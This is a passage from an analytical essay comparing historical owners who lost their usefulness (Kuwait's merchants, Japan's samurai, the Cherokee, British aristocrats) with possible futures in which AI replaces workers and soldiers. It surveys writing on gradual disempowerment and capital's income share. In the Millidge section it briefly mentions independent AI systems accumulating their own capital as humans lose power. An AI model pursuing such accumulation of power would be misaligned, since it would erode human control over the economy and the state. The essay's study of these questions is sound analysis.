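Norway already had a stable democracy and an effective tax service when companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad. The fund held nearly 20 trillion kroner at the end of 2024. Most parties in parliament accept a rule that governments should, on average, spend only the fund's expected yearly return, estimated at 3%. Norwegians still pay high taxes on wages and elect the people who decide how to spend the money.

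A state with large oil revenues could in principle ignore its citizens, but Norway's institutions were in place before the oil money arrived. Its politicians still need votes, and its economy still needs workers. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, so it depends on other states to enforce its property rights.

Before Kuwait had oil, its monarch depended on merchants, who paid customs duties and lent him money. The merchants could also leave, and when a ruler raised taxes on pearling around 1910, several leading ones moved to Bahrain until he gave way. Jill Crystal describes in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) how oil income later freed the ruling family from this dependence. The merchants lost much of their political influence, but the rulers left them their businesses and made them richer with government contracts, generous prices for land and protection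 from foreign competitors.

This ruler largely stopped needing owners' money but still protected their property. Doing so was cheap, because oil income was large compared with what the merchants wanted. The merchants also knew how to organise, having led a movement for an elected council in 1938. The bargain suggests that rulers may prefer to buy peace when they can afford it, though one small country can't show how often they do.

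Kuwait's citizens also kept some political power. *Kuwait* (al Khouri 2008) reports that oil brought in 93.2% of government revenue in the financial year 2007/8. But turnout in that year's parliamentary election was 70%, and members of parliament questioned ministers about corruption. Al Khouri argued that oil money could reduce the need for repression by keeping society stable, and noted that the ruling family had the last word in politics. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, so citizens' influence had depended partly on the emir's tolerance.

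Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population and do most of the work in private companies, but they can't vote. Citizens receive public jobs, free health care and subsidies, though the oil industry doesn't need most of them as workers. Being needed as a worker is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a share of the country's wealth. That share depends more on citizenship, which the government controls.

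Oil states are only a rough guide to a future in which nobody needs human labour, even if oil income resembles income from AI. Kuwait's rulers still need people to staff the police, the army and the ministries, and a ruler who treated all of them badly could not stay in power for long. Oil states also need foreigners to buy their oil and often to defend them. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the emir fled, and an American-led coalition restored him the following year. Buyers and protectors can impose conditions, and a low oil price can force a government to tax its people again.

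All of this probably makes oil states kinder to their citizens than a fully automated state would have to be. But if machines produced much more per person than oil does, an automated state could support its whole population, and leave owners with some of their wealth, at a smaller sacrifice. Oil income is limited, so only a country with few citizens can afford to pay them all generously.

### The need for soldiers

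Rulers have needed people to fight as well as to work. If technology determines the size of armies, it may also affect the bargaining power of the people who serve in them. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examines thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that armies grew much larger in the nineteenth century, once railways could move and supply huge numbers of men, and shrank again in the late twentieth century, when missiles and precision weapons made such numbers less useful. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, had little clear effect on the share of the population that served.

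The evidence is that army sizes changed as the technologies spread, and the researchers checked other explanations such as war and political change. But thirteen countries are a small sample, and they aren't independent tests because great powers copy and respond to one another. The study also measures how many people served, not what they received in return.

In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage examined one possible return for mass military service, higher taxes on the rich. Campaigners had argued that a state that could conscript poor men's lives could also conscript rich men's money. The study compared changes in the top rate of income tax between countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War and countries that did not. This comparison removes differences that existed before the war, but not the effects of everything else that happened during it.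 The countries that mobilised raised their top rates much further. The US rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

The need for soldiers has protected owners, because soldiers could refuse to help a ruler seize property, but it has also hurt them, because mass service strengthened the case for taxing wealth. An automated army would weaken both effects. Smaller armies have not had dramatic effects so far. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its citizens kept their votes and most of their property. But its army still has more than 400,000 volunteers, and its government still raises most of its revenue from people who work.

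## Historical cases of owners who were no longer needed

In the 1860s Japan's rulers still paid hereditary incomes to a class of warriors who had fought no major war for over two centuries. A new government began to conscript commoners in 1873, and by 1878 it had replaced the warriors' incomes with bonds that few of them managed to keep. The Cherokee in the United States and the landed families of Britain also owned valuable property when people in power had little use for their services, or less than before.

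All of these owners ended up with a smaller share of wealth, through different combinations of seizure, taxation and dilution. Seizure takes an owner's property or cancels a claim, while taxation takes part of the property under general rules. Dilution lowers an owner's share of total wealth without taking anything, because other wealth grows faster. If a family's fortune grows by 1% a year and the country's wealth by 2.5%, the family will be 2.7 times as rich after a century, but its share of the country's wealth will have fallen by 77%.

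### Japan's samurai

Samurai and their families made up 5 or 6% of Japan's population of about thirty million, according to Sakeda and Akita in *The Samurai Disestablished*. They served either the shogun, Japan's military ruler, or one of some 250 to 300 lords called daimyo. Satoru Nakamura (1985) explains in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (1)* that the lords had moved their retainers off the land and into castle towns, where most lived on hereditary stipends of rice. Some worked as officials, but long peace had left far more samurai than the lords could employ. The sequel, *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, puts stipends at more than half of a typical domain's spending.

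In 1868 an alliance of domains overthrew the shogun and formed a government under the Meiji emperor. Most of its leaders were samurai themselves, but they soon began to cut samurai stipends, starting with the losing side. The shogun's own retainers lost about 82% of their income in less than two years. Those who had followed his family into exile in Shizuoka fared worst, and men whose estates had produced 3,000 koku of rice or more (a koku is about five bushels) now received 18. Elsewhere, many domains cut the stipends of their highest retainers to a tenth and left those of the lowest almost unchanged.

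The lords did much better. In 1869 they formally returned their domains to the emperor, and the government let each of them keep a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income. Many had previously spent less than that on their own households. The lords still had troops in 1869, so the government had good reason to buy their consent. By August 1871 it was strong enough to abolish the domains.

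The government also took over the domains' debts. All the creditors had legal claims on the same debtors, but the government favoured the ones who could cause trouble. It cancelled 39.3 million of 74.1 million yen in domestic loans, and gave most of the remaining lenders bonds that traded in 1875 at either 16% or 54% of their face value. The big moneylenders of Osaka went bankrupt one after another. But the government quietly allowed domains to repay farmers more than 3.6 million yen, because it feared an armed rebellion. It also paid foreign lenders 3.45 million yen in cash, out of the 4 million they claimed.

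Conscription ended the samurai's monopoly on military service in January 1873. In December the government introduced a tax of up to 35% on stipends to help pay for the army. It also offered six years' income to anyone who gave up a stipend below 100 koku. Half of this came in cash and half in government certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. About 95,000 samurai eventually accepted, but many were so poor that they spent the money on food and rent, and the government stopped the scheme in 1875.

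A few samurai thought they had no right to their stipends. Sakeda and Akita translate an 1874 letter by Abei Iwane, a samurai whose domain had fought against the new government. He complained that his governor would not let him give up his stipend, which he called unearned income, and argued that each day a man lived on it, he robbed someone else of a day's labour. Only 10 to 20% of the samurai in his area were willing to do the same.

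In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory. It argued that stipends had lost their justification when the bond between lord and retainer ended, and that they were consuming about a third of its revenue. Samurai Archives, a wiki that relies on a textbook by the historian Andrew Gordon, puts their share as high as half around 1873, before the tax and the voluntary scheme reduced it. Each recipient now got bonds worth a certain number of years' stipend, on terms that varied with rank:

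| Yearly stipend | Recipients | Bonds received, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen and more | 519 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 34–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 15,377 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 46–74% |
| Under 100 yen | 262,317 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 88–98% |
| Stipends that holders had been free to sell | 35,304 | 10 | 10% | not given |

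A samurai with a stipend of 25 yen a year, for example, received bonds for 350 yen, which paid him 24.50 yen a year. About 92% of the bonds issued on the best terms, shown in the last row, went to Kagoshima, formerly the domain of Satsuma, which had supplied many of the government's leaders and had more armed samurai than any other domain.

The settlement was harder on the poor than the percentages make it look. Samurai in the lowest group received on average 29 yen a year in interest, or 8 sen a day, while a labourer earned 24 sen a day. A poor family needed at least 100 yen a year. Nakamura concludes that about 95% of recipients could not have lived on their interest even at the lowest standard of living. The great lords lost more than half of their income, but they had started with so much that they remained rich. Sixty-seven of them received more than 100,000 yen each, which put them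 among the wealthiest people in Japan for decades.

Samurai in several towns rebelled in the autumn of 1876. The largest revolt began in Kagoshima early in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the government, and the conscript army took eight months to defeat it. The loss of stipends was only one of the rebels' grievances. In 1872 Saigō had enthusiastically supported a plan to cut stipends by a third and buy out the rest. A bank that the former lords had founded with their bonds lent the government 15 million yen, so the lords' money probably helped pay for the war against former retainers.

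Japanese farmers gained more from protesting than the samurai did. Tens of thousands rioted against the new land tax in late 1876, and although the government punished 57,000 people in four prefectures, it also cut the tax by a sixth. The government could replace samurai with conscripts, but it still needed farmers to pay the land tax, which supplied most of its revenue.

The samurai's bonds soon lost much of their value. The government had printed money to pay for the war, and Shindo (1954), in *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*, dates the resulting inflation to 1878–81. The price of rice roughly doubled, so a fixed 29 yen bought about half as much rice. Bond prices also fell, and many samurai had to sell or mortgage their bonds. In the prefectures for which Nakamura found records, samurai still held only 17.8% of their bonds in 1882–83, and around Osaka only 6.7%. When a new finance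 minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, brought prices down in the early 1880s, the interest regained its purchasing power, but this mostly benefited the people who had bought the bonds.

Nakamura describes the process as formally compensation but in fact close to confiscation. By his figures, the interest on all the bonds and buyouts came to about 42% of what lords and samurai had received in 1869. Aristocrats in some other countries kept more. In Prussia, lords who gave up their feudal rights could take between a third and a half of their peasants' land. In France, however, the revolutionaries promised lords 20 to 25 years' worth of rent in 1790, then cancelled the promise three years later when the farmers objected to paying. Samurai had no land to keep, only a claim on government money that officials wanted to spend on other things.

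The samurai could at least look for work. Some became teachers, policemen or officials, and many more became labourers.

### The Cherokee and other Native nations

For much of the eighteenth century, European colonists had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Native nations. They bought deerskins and furs from Native hunters, and Britain, France and Spain competed for Native allies. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how this balance let Native people around the Great Lakes bargain with empires, none of which could defeat them alone. The balance there ended after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped supporting its allies. In the South, Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819. Cherokee soldiers had fought beside General Andrew Jackson in 1814, but by the 1820s the United States no longer needed them, and the deerskin trade had collapsed. Southern planters wanted land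 for cotton and used enslaved people to work it.

The legal position of Native owners also weakened. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court considered the claims of speculators who had bought land from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations before American independence. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Native people had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. He explained that "conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny." With only one possible buyer, Native owners had to accept a low price or keep the land, and keeping it depended on the same government's protection.

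The Cherokee still had treaties that guaranteed their territory, and they adopted many of their neighbours' institutions. They had a written constitution by 1827 and a newspaper by 1828, and the richest of them owned plantations and slaves. Georgia responded by extending its laws over Cherokee land and barring Cherokees from testifying against white people. Prospectors poured in after gold was discovered. The state then divided the land into more than 50,000 lots and gave them away by lottery, so tens of thousands of ordinary Georgians hoped to profit from the seizure. When the principal chief, John Ross, came home from negotiations in Washington in 1835, he found a lottery winner's family living in his house.

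Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Thousands of northerners had petitioned against it, and the House of Representatives approved it by only 102 votes to 97. The act let the president offer Native nations in the east land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. It did not openly authorise him to force them out, but a nation that refused could expect no protection from its state government.

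Georgia sentenced the missionary Samuel Worcester to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Jackson wrote to a friend that it was stillborn because the court could not make Georgia obey. Worcester stayed in prison until he accepted a pardon the following January. The Cherokee lost their land even though the country's highest court had confirmed their rights, which makes the case a particularly clear example of the gap between the legal claim about property and the causal one.

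In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's eastern territory for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Ross collected thousands of signatures against it, but the Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained in the East. A common estimate is that 4,000 died in camps and on the journey, though estimates vary.

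Among the groups that managed to stay were some of the Cherokee and Seminoles, though neither kept much of what it had owned. Several hundred Cherokee in North Carolina lived outside the nation's boundaries and relied on a white trader, William Holland Thomas, whose legal standing the courts recognised. He bought land for them and held it in his own name. In Florida, the Seminoles fought for seven years and made removal cost more than the land was worth, and the government eventually gave up trying to remove the last few hundred.

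The next great loss of land came through the Dawes Act of 1887, which supporters presented as a gift of private property. It allowed the president to divide reservations into individual farms, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held each farm in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it and had to pay tax on it. Settlers could buy the remaining "surplus" land. Native nations owned about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were surplus land, and most of the rest were farms that owners had sold or lost for unpaid taxes. The Cherokee were exempt at first, but a law of 1898 forced them to divide their new territory too.

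Private titles encouraged squatters near Buenos Aires to invest in their homes, but they had worse results on Native American reservations, where officials decided who got which farm and when each owner was competent to sell it. In *Indians, Bureaucrats, and Land* (1981), the economist Leonard Carlson found that the government divided reservations sooner where settlers most wanted the land, and that Native farming declined afterwards. This pattern fits settlers' demand better than an effort to help Native farmers, which would have started with the nations best prepared for private farming. However, Carlson could not observe officials' motives directly.

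The Osage of Oklahoma came closest to being rentiers. They had bought their own reservation and kept its oil and gas in common ownership when they divided the surface in 1906. Each of 2,229 people received an equal share of the royalties, and by the early 1920s these shares had made many Osage rich. Congress and the local courts then put many of them under white guardians, who controlled their spending and often stole from them. *Killers of the Flower Moon* (Grann 2017) investigates a series of murders in which white neighbours and husbands killed Osage people to inherit their shares. In 1925 Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting the shares. The royalties kept coming, so the legal claim held, but for years local courts and police did little to protect its owners.

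*Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (Justin Farrell and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Native nations in the United States have lost almost 99% of their land since European contact.

Owners who lost their land might have kept more of it if their labour had been needed, but they might also have been forced to work. Spanish colonists in central Mexico relied on Native villages for food, tribute and labour. The Spanish crown recognised many villages' right to their fields, but it also forced villagers to work in mines and on estates.

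### Britain's landed families

In the early 1870s fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The economic historian Eric L. Jones notes that estates of over 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England. Landowners filled the House of Lords, which could veto any law, and held most of the seats in the House of Commons. Their younger sons served as army officers, and the landowners themselves governed the countryside as magistrates.

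British landowners lost many of their functions in government and the army within twenty years. The government stopped selling army commissions in 1871 and compensated the officers who had paid for theirs. Competitive examinations opened the civil service to outsiders, and elected councils took over county government in 1888. Wider voting rights and secret ballots made tenants harder to control. Land also became less important because railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat fell from about 55 shillings a quarter in the early 1870s to 23 in 1894, and rents in some wheat-growing counties fell by half. Prussian landowners persuaded their government to tax imported grain. In Britain, urban voters wanted cheap bread, and landowners never got a similar tariff.

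The state then began to tax estates more heavily when their owners died. The Liberal chancellor William Harcourt introduced a new estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8%. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and after two elections the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones. The Lords then passed the Parliament Act of 1911, under which they could no longer block tax bills and could only delay most others. The top rate of estate duty reached 40% in 1919, 65% during the Second World War and 80% by 1950.

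Spreading these rates over time makes them easier to compare with a yearly expropriation hazard. If an estate passes to an heir every 30 years, a duty of 8% costs the family about as much as losing 0.3% of its wealth each year. At 40% the yearly cost is 1.7%, and at 80% it is 5.2%. That is more than most estates earned, so most families could not have paid the highest rate in full each generation and still lived off their land. This came close to slow expropriation, but it differed from what happened to the Cherokee because owners knew the rules in advance and had lawyers to help them avoid the duty.

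Many landowners chose to sell. In *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century*, F. M. L. Thompson (1963) accepted a contemporary estimate that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. In *End of the Old Order?*, John Beckett and Michael Turner (2007) re-examined the figures and argued that the estimate was much too high. The sellers received a market price, often from their own tenants. By Thompson's figures, a family that exchanged land for securities in the 1920s could more than double its income, since land yielded around 3% and securities 7 or 8%.

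Tenants in Ireland organised rent strikes and boycotts against their landlords from 1879 onwards. Under an act of 1903, the government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a bonus of 12% on top of the price. The landlords lost their estates, but they still had many friends in Parliament, and a wealthy state made sure they were paid.

In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Matthew Bond and Julien Morton used all the available probate records for hereditary peers, which list what they left when they died. They found that peers' average wealth didn't fall during the agricultural depression, which historians had long described as ruinous for them. Serious decline in the average began only with the Second World War, though the wealth of businessmen who had recently received titles masked an earlier decline among the old families. These new peers started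 out much richer, but the difference disappeared over time, which suggests that the losses had more to do with taxes and politics than with any special weakness of landed families.

According to a summary of this research in The Conversation, peers' average wealth in modern money was more than £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Their wealth has therefore recovered to about three-quarters of its early twentieth-century level. But Britain's average income per person is now roughly five times higher than it was then, so peers' wealth has fallen by about 85% relative to income. Most of this remaining gap is due to the growth in average income, although the earlier fall to £5 million was mostly a real loss of wealth.

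The probate records have a serious gap because Bond and Morton left out wealth in trusts and family settlements, and much of the old families' land was held in those settlements. The records could therefore understate the damage that falling land prices did before 1900. They also omit wealth that families later hid from the tax authorities. Bond and Morton cite an estimate by the economist Neil Cummins that hidden wealth accounts for 20 to 32% of the apparent decline of Britain's richest people up to 1992.

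The peers' losses were also part of a wider levelling of wealth. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. *Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins, 2021) uses every English death and probate record from 1892 to 1992 and finds that this levelling stalled in the middle of the 20th century. The Conversation reports that the average peer stayed in the richest 1% throughout, and calls this remarkable for a group that nobody can join by making money. However, governments continued to give hereditary titles to rich businessmen until the 1960s.

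Other evidence shows that old fortunes fade slowly. *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2014) followed families with rare surnames over five generations and found that about 70% of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passed to the next generation. At that rate, if a man is 100 times as rich as the average person, his children will typically be about 25 times as rich as the average, his grandchildren 9.5 times and his great-grandchildren 5 times. Very high death duties seem to have had little effect on this. *Who Owns England?* (Shrubsole, 2019) estimates that aristocrats and gentry still own about 30% of the land in England.

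### Millidge's comparison with humanity

Some people expect that humans could live off their shares in an economy run by AI, much as aristocrats lived off their land. The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the history of the aristocracy to argue that humans would not stay in charge for long. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Instead, they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without having their property seized.

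Millidge gives several reasons. The best returns came from new kinds of capital that landowners knew little about. They could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth took place in new firms that needed little outside money. The people who ran these firms understood them better than investors did and kept much of the profit. If established owners capture 99% of the new wealth each time the economy renews its capital, their share halves after about 69 rounds, and if they capture only half, it halves every round. Millidge thinks the figure has usually been below 50%, and that rapid growth would shorten the rounds. He expects people who own capital to become much richer in absolute terms while losing economic power. He also argues that independent AI systems could accumulate their own capital.

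The British evidence supports his forecast better than his explanation. Peers are still rich, and their share of national wealth has fallen enormously. But landed families were near the height of their wealth in the 1870s, about a century after the Industrial Revolution began. According to The Conversation, peers' wealth did not follow the price of land, which suggests that many had invested successfully in other things. Some owned coal mines or city streets, and others joined company boards or married heiresses. Dilution accounts for much of the long decline, but taxation determined its timing. The steepest losses came when governments fought two world wars and taxed all large fortunes to pay for them, including those of the industrialists who had supposedly outcompeted the aristocracy.

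If taxation mattered this much, the comparison with the British aristocracy is less reassuring for owners in an AI economy. British landowners lost their political dominance to voters who relied on the same courts, and to businessmen who wanted secure property as much as they did. Neither group would have been safer if the state could take estates without payment. Russian nobles faced different successors and lost their land within months of the 1917 revolution. Millidge acknowledges that his argument assumes peace. It shows how owners could become marginal even if everyone kept respecting their rights, but the aristocracy's history can't show whether superintelligent systems would respect them.

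Change would also be faster than it was for British landowners, who had decades to notice that railways paid better than wheat. Suppose the economy grew by 30% a year and a household's investments by 25%. After ten years the household would be more than nine times richer, but its share of all wealth would have fallen by about a third. After fifty years the share would have fallen by 86%. Unlike the aristocrats, an ordinary investor could buy a fund that tracks the stock market, but the fund would not include companies that never sold shares to the public.

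### Comparing the outcomes

The Japanese lords and ordinary samurai need separate columns, because the same government treated them so differently.

| | Japan's lords | Ordinary samurai | Native nations in the US | Britain's landed families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to those in power | Little after 1871 | Low once conscripts replaced them, though some became officials | Low after 1815, when rival empires withdrew | Falling, but their land and savings still mattered |
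| Capacity to resist | Domain troops until 1871 | Defeated in 1877 | Mostly low, higher for the Seminoles | A veto in Parliament until 1911 |
| Political voice | Close ties to the government | Leaders came from their class, but there was no parliament until 1890 | No seats in Congress, and not all could vote even after 1924 | Strong, then declining |
| Shared legal standing with the enforcers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
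| Compensation | Bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' stipend | Bonds worth up to 14 years' stipend | Low payments, often under duress | Market prices for land sold, none for taxes |
| Share kept | 34–44% of their 1876 income, and great wealth | 88–98% of their income on paper for most, but under a fifth of the bonds by 1883 | About 35% of their 1887 land by 1934 | About 25% of their peak wealth after 1945, and 75% after 2008 |

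How the owners fared correlates most closely with whether they shared legal standing with the officials who enforced the rules. The three groups that belonged to the same legal community as those officials received formal compensation or sold at market prices, and most of their members stayed in their homes. The Cherokee had treaties, a constitution and a Supreme Court judgment, but Georgia would not hear their testimony. Political voice correlates with the outcomes in a similar way. Usefulness correlates less closely, since all four groups had lost much of theirs but fared very differently.

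The effect of owners' capacity to resist is harder to judge. The samurai fought and lost, while British peers gave up their veto without a fight and kept far more. But threats that the government took seriously seem to have worked. Japan paid the farmers it feared and let its moneylenders go bankrupt, and Britain paid Irish landlords generously after their tenants had made the old system unworkable. Both governments acted because people other than the owners could cause trouble, and the Irish landlords benefited only because they also had influence in Parliament.

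This comparison cannot establish what caused the outcomes. Four factors and only four groups leave far too many possible explanations, and the factors tend to occur together. The group without shared legal standing also had no votes and faced intense racial prejudice, so the table cannot separate the effects of these disadvantages. Losing property can also weaken a group's voice and its power to resist, so causes are hard to tell from effects. The last row mixes income, acres and wealth at death because no common measure exists.

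These cases are also a biased sample, because the groups are famous for having declined. A fairer sample would include owners who lost their function but kept their wealth, such as Kuwait's merchants. Comparisons within a single country, such as those between the different creditors of Japan's domains, are more informative because the same officials made the decisions at about the same time. But the groups compared still differed in several ways.

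Every government in these cases still needed large numbers of people. Japan needed conscripts and farmers' taxes, Georgia's politicians needed the votes of men who entered the land lottery, and Britain's chancellors needed millions of workers and soldiers. In each case, part of what the old owners lost went to people whom the government needed more. If machines replaced nearly all workers and soldiers, governments would have less reason to redistribute property in this way, and also less reason to protect it.

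## Arguments about states that no longer need workers

Governments have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Several recent writers ask how a government would treat its citizens if obedient machines could do all of this and people still controlled both the government and the machines. They write mostly about wages, welfare and democracy, but their arguments also matter to property owners, because a government that no longer needed workers might or might not still need investors.

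### How workers hold power over a government

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, examines how AI could weaken both reasons.

Taxes are the most familiar source of people's leverage over the state. A government that relies on taxing people's work collects more if they are educated, healthy and confident that courts will protect what they build. If AI companies produced most of a country's income, the government could tax those companies instead, and would lose little revenue if its schools got worse. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine compare this with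 Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. They would take a rise in the corporate share towards these levels as a sign that governments were ceasing to depend on their people.

Citizens have some leverage over a government that relies on human soldiers and police. These forces come from the population, so a government that harms the population too much may lose their support, and individual officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to weaken both of these limits on governments, and AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow.

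Officials can also delay or soften a policy they think is wrong. Rulers would find AI systems attractive because systems that stayed under control would not do this or build up power of their own. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might write laws too complex for people to understand. An owner would then need another AI system to find out what she owned and whether the government could lawfully take it.

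Finally, workers can go on strike. But as Ben Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?*, strikes and resistance to conscription would be useless once nobody needed workers or conscripts.

Garfinkel draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to argue that industry made elites more willing to accept democracy. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because a car factory is harder to divide than an estate, and owners can build the next one elsewhere. They also had more to lose from unrest, which could spread quickly in cities and disrupt long supply chains. Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. Voters who lived on welfare would have more reason to demand a large part of the owners' wealth, and machines could put down revolts. Owners might therefore be tempted to support a dictator who promised to protect them from voters, even though this would leave them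 defenceless against the dictator.

### How strong the argument is

Garfinkel also notes that democracy was rare for about five thousand years and has been common for only two hundred. Many trends of that length have reversed, but a reader of his essay objected that we can infer little from those reversals without also counting the trends that lasted.

Drago and Laine rely mainly on the example of rentier states, where the statistical evidence is mixed. They also discuss a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, the two countries earned similar resource income per person, just over $8,000, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog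 argue that rulers share resource income when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw such concessions, and that AI would make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

A formal model that isn't about AI suggests that the speed of automation could matter. In the model that Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, presents, the elite shares only as much as it must to prevent a revolution. People rebel only when their living standards fall well below what they are used to, and they gradually get used to less. The time during which a revolt is possible is roughly

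**k = (1/γ) ln(Δ/ε),**

where Δ is the initial loss, ε is the smallest loss that would make people rebel, and γ is the speed at which they adapt. Suppose the loss is eight times the minimum and people get used to half of it every two years. It then takes three halvings, or six years, before they no longer rebel. Ova's own estimates range from about four to nine years. If this is right, a sudden loss of wages would be more dangerous to a government than a slow one, and a government that survived the first decade could stop paying for peace.

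Ova's figures also suggest that fear of revolution can't be the whole explanation. In 2019 the United States, Britain and Finland had almost equally unequal incomes before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients of 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it.) After taxes and benefits, the coefficients were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Greater fear of revolution among Finland's elite is unlikely to explain why Finland redistributes more. Differences in elections, parties and expectations are a likelier explanation, and these would not disappear as soon as machines replaced all workers.

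Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider AI that can do nearly everything people can, and point out that rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers value little. The elderly are weak evidence that states would support people whose work they don't need, because the elderly vote in large numbers and most workers expect to grow old. People with severe disabilities from birth are a better example because they have little economic or political power, though the taxpayers who support them have both. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, writes that economic growth and capable governments may soften the effects of AI in advanced democracies.

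Drago and Laine doubt that such habits would survive competition between countries. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect* by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so it could arm only a small elite, who fought in chariots and dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. If governments had machines to fight for them, power would become more concentrated again.

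The pressure would be greater if economies grew quickly by reinvesting what machines produced. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year, while the other gives its citizens a tenth of what it could have reinvested and grows by 27%. After 20 years the first economy would be about 60% larger than the second. But the gap matters only if the larger country threatens the smaller one, and defence may be easier than conquest.

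The order in which machines replace people could also matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of influence. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Political conflict could interrupt both. If AI replaced office workers years before robots could replace soldiers, millions of people would lose their jobs while they still had votes and the government still needed human troops. They could use those years to win lasting protections, or to take the property of the companies that had replaced them.

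Owners would lose their leverage later than workers, because they would still have income to tax. Drago and Laine expect landlords, energy companies and AI companies to earn more than ever. But that income protects owners only while the ruler needs them to run their assets or invest in new ones, as in the earlier example of a ruler choosing between taxing an asset and seizing it.

### Why capital could receive nearly all income

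In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine what would happen if owners kept their claims. They begin with Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but would be right about a future in which robots can replace workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour, at least in the United States. If robots could use the hammers themselves, accumulating capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages in this way.

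A standard production function makes the difference clearer. Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and output

Y = (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily capital can replace labour. If it is negative, production stops without workers. If it is between 0 and 1, production can continue without them. When each input earns what it adds to output, the capital share is

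**0.4K^ρ / (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ).**

With K = L = 1, capital's share is 40%. If ρ = −1 and capital grows a hundredfold, its share falls to 0.7%. In reality the share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40%, because new technology also made each worker more productive. The table shows what happens if the number of workers stays the same and ρ = 0.5, so that capital can replace labour.

| Amount of capital | Capital share | Output lost if every worker goes on strike |
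|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 84% |
| 100 | 87% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 3% |

Workers' power to disrupt the economy thus disappears along with their share of income, even if their pay doesn't fall. In the second row, total wages are 4.6 times as high as in the first, and Trammell and Patel accept that wages could become very high even under full automation. But a government could easily survive a strike that cut output by 3%. If machines became cheap enough to undercut a living wage, workers would lose their income as well as their leverage.

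Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also find that capital's share of income approaches 100%, but they separate machines from software. Anyone with the program and a suitable computer can run another copy of an AI system, so computers and robots become the scarce input. Income from AI software may rise sharply at first, but its share of total income eventually falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines.

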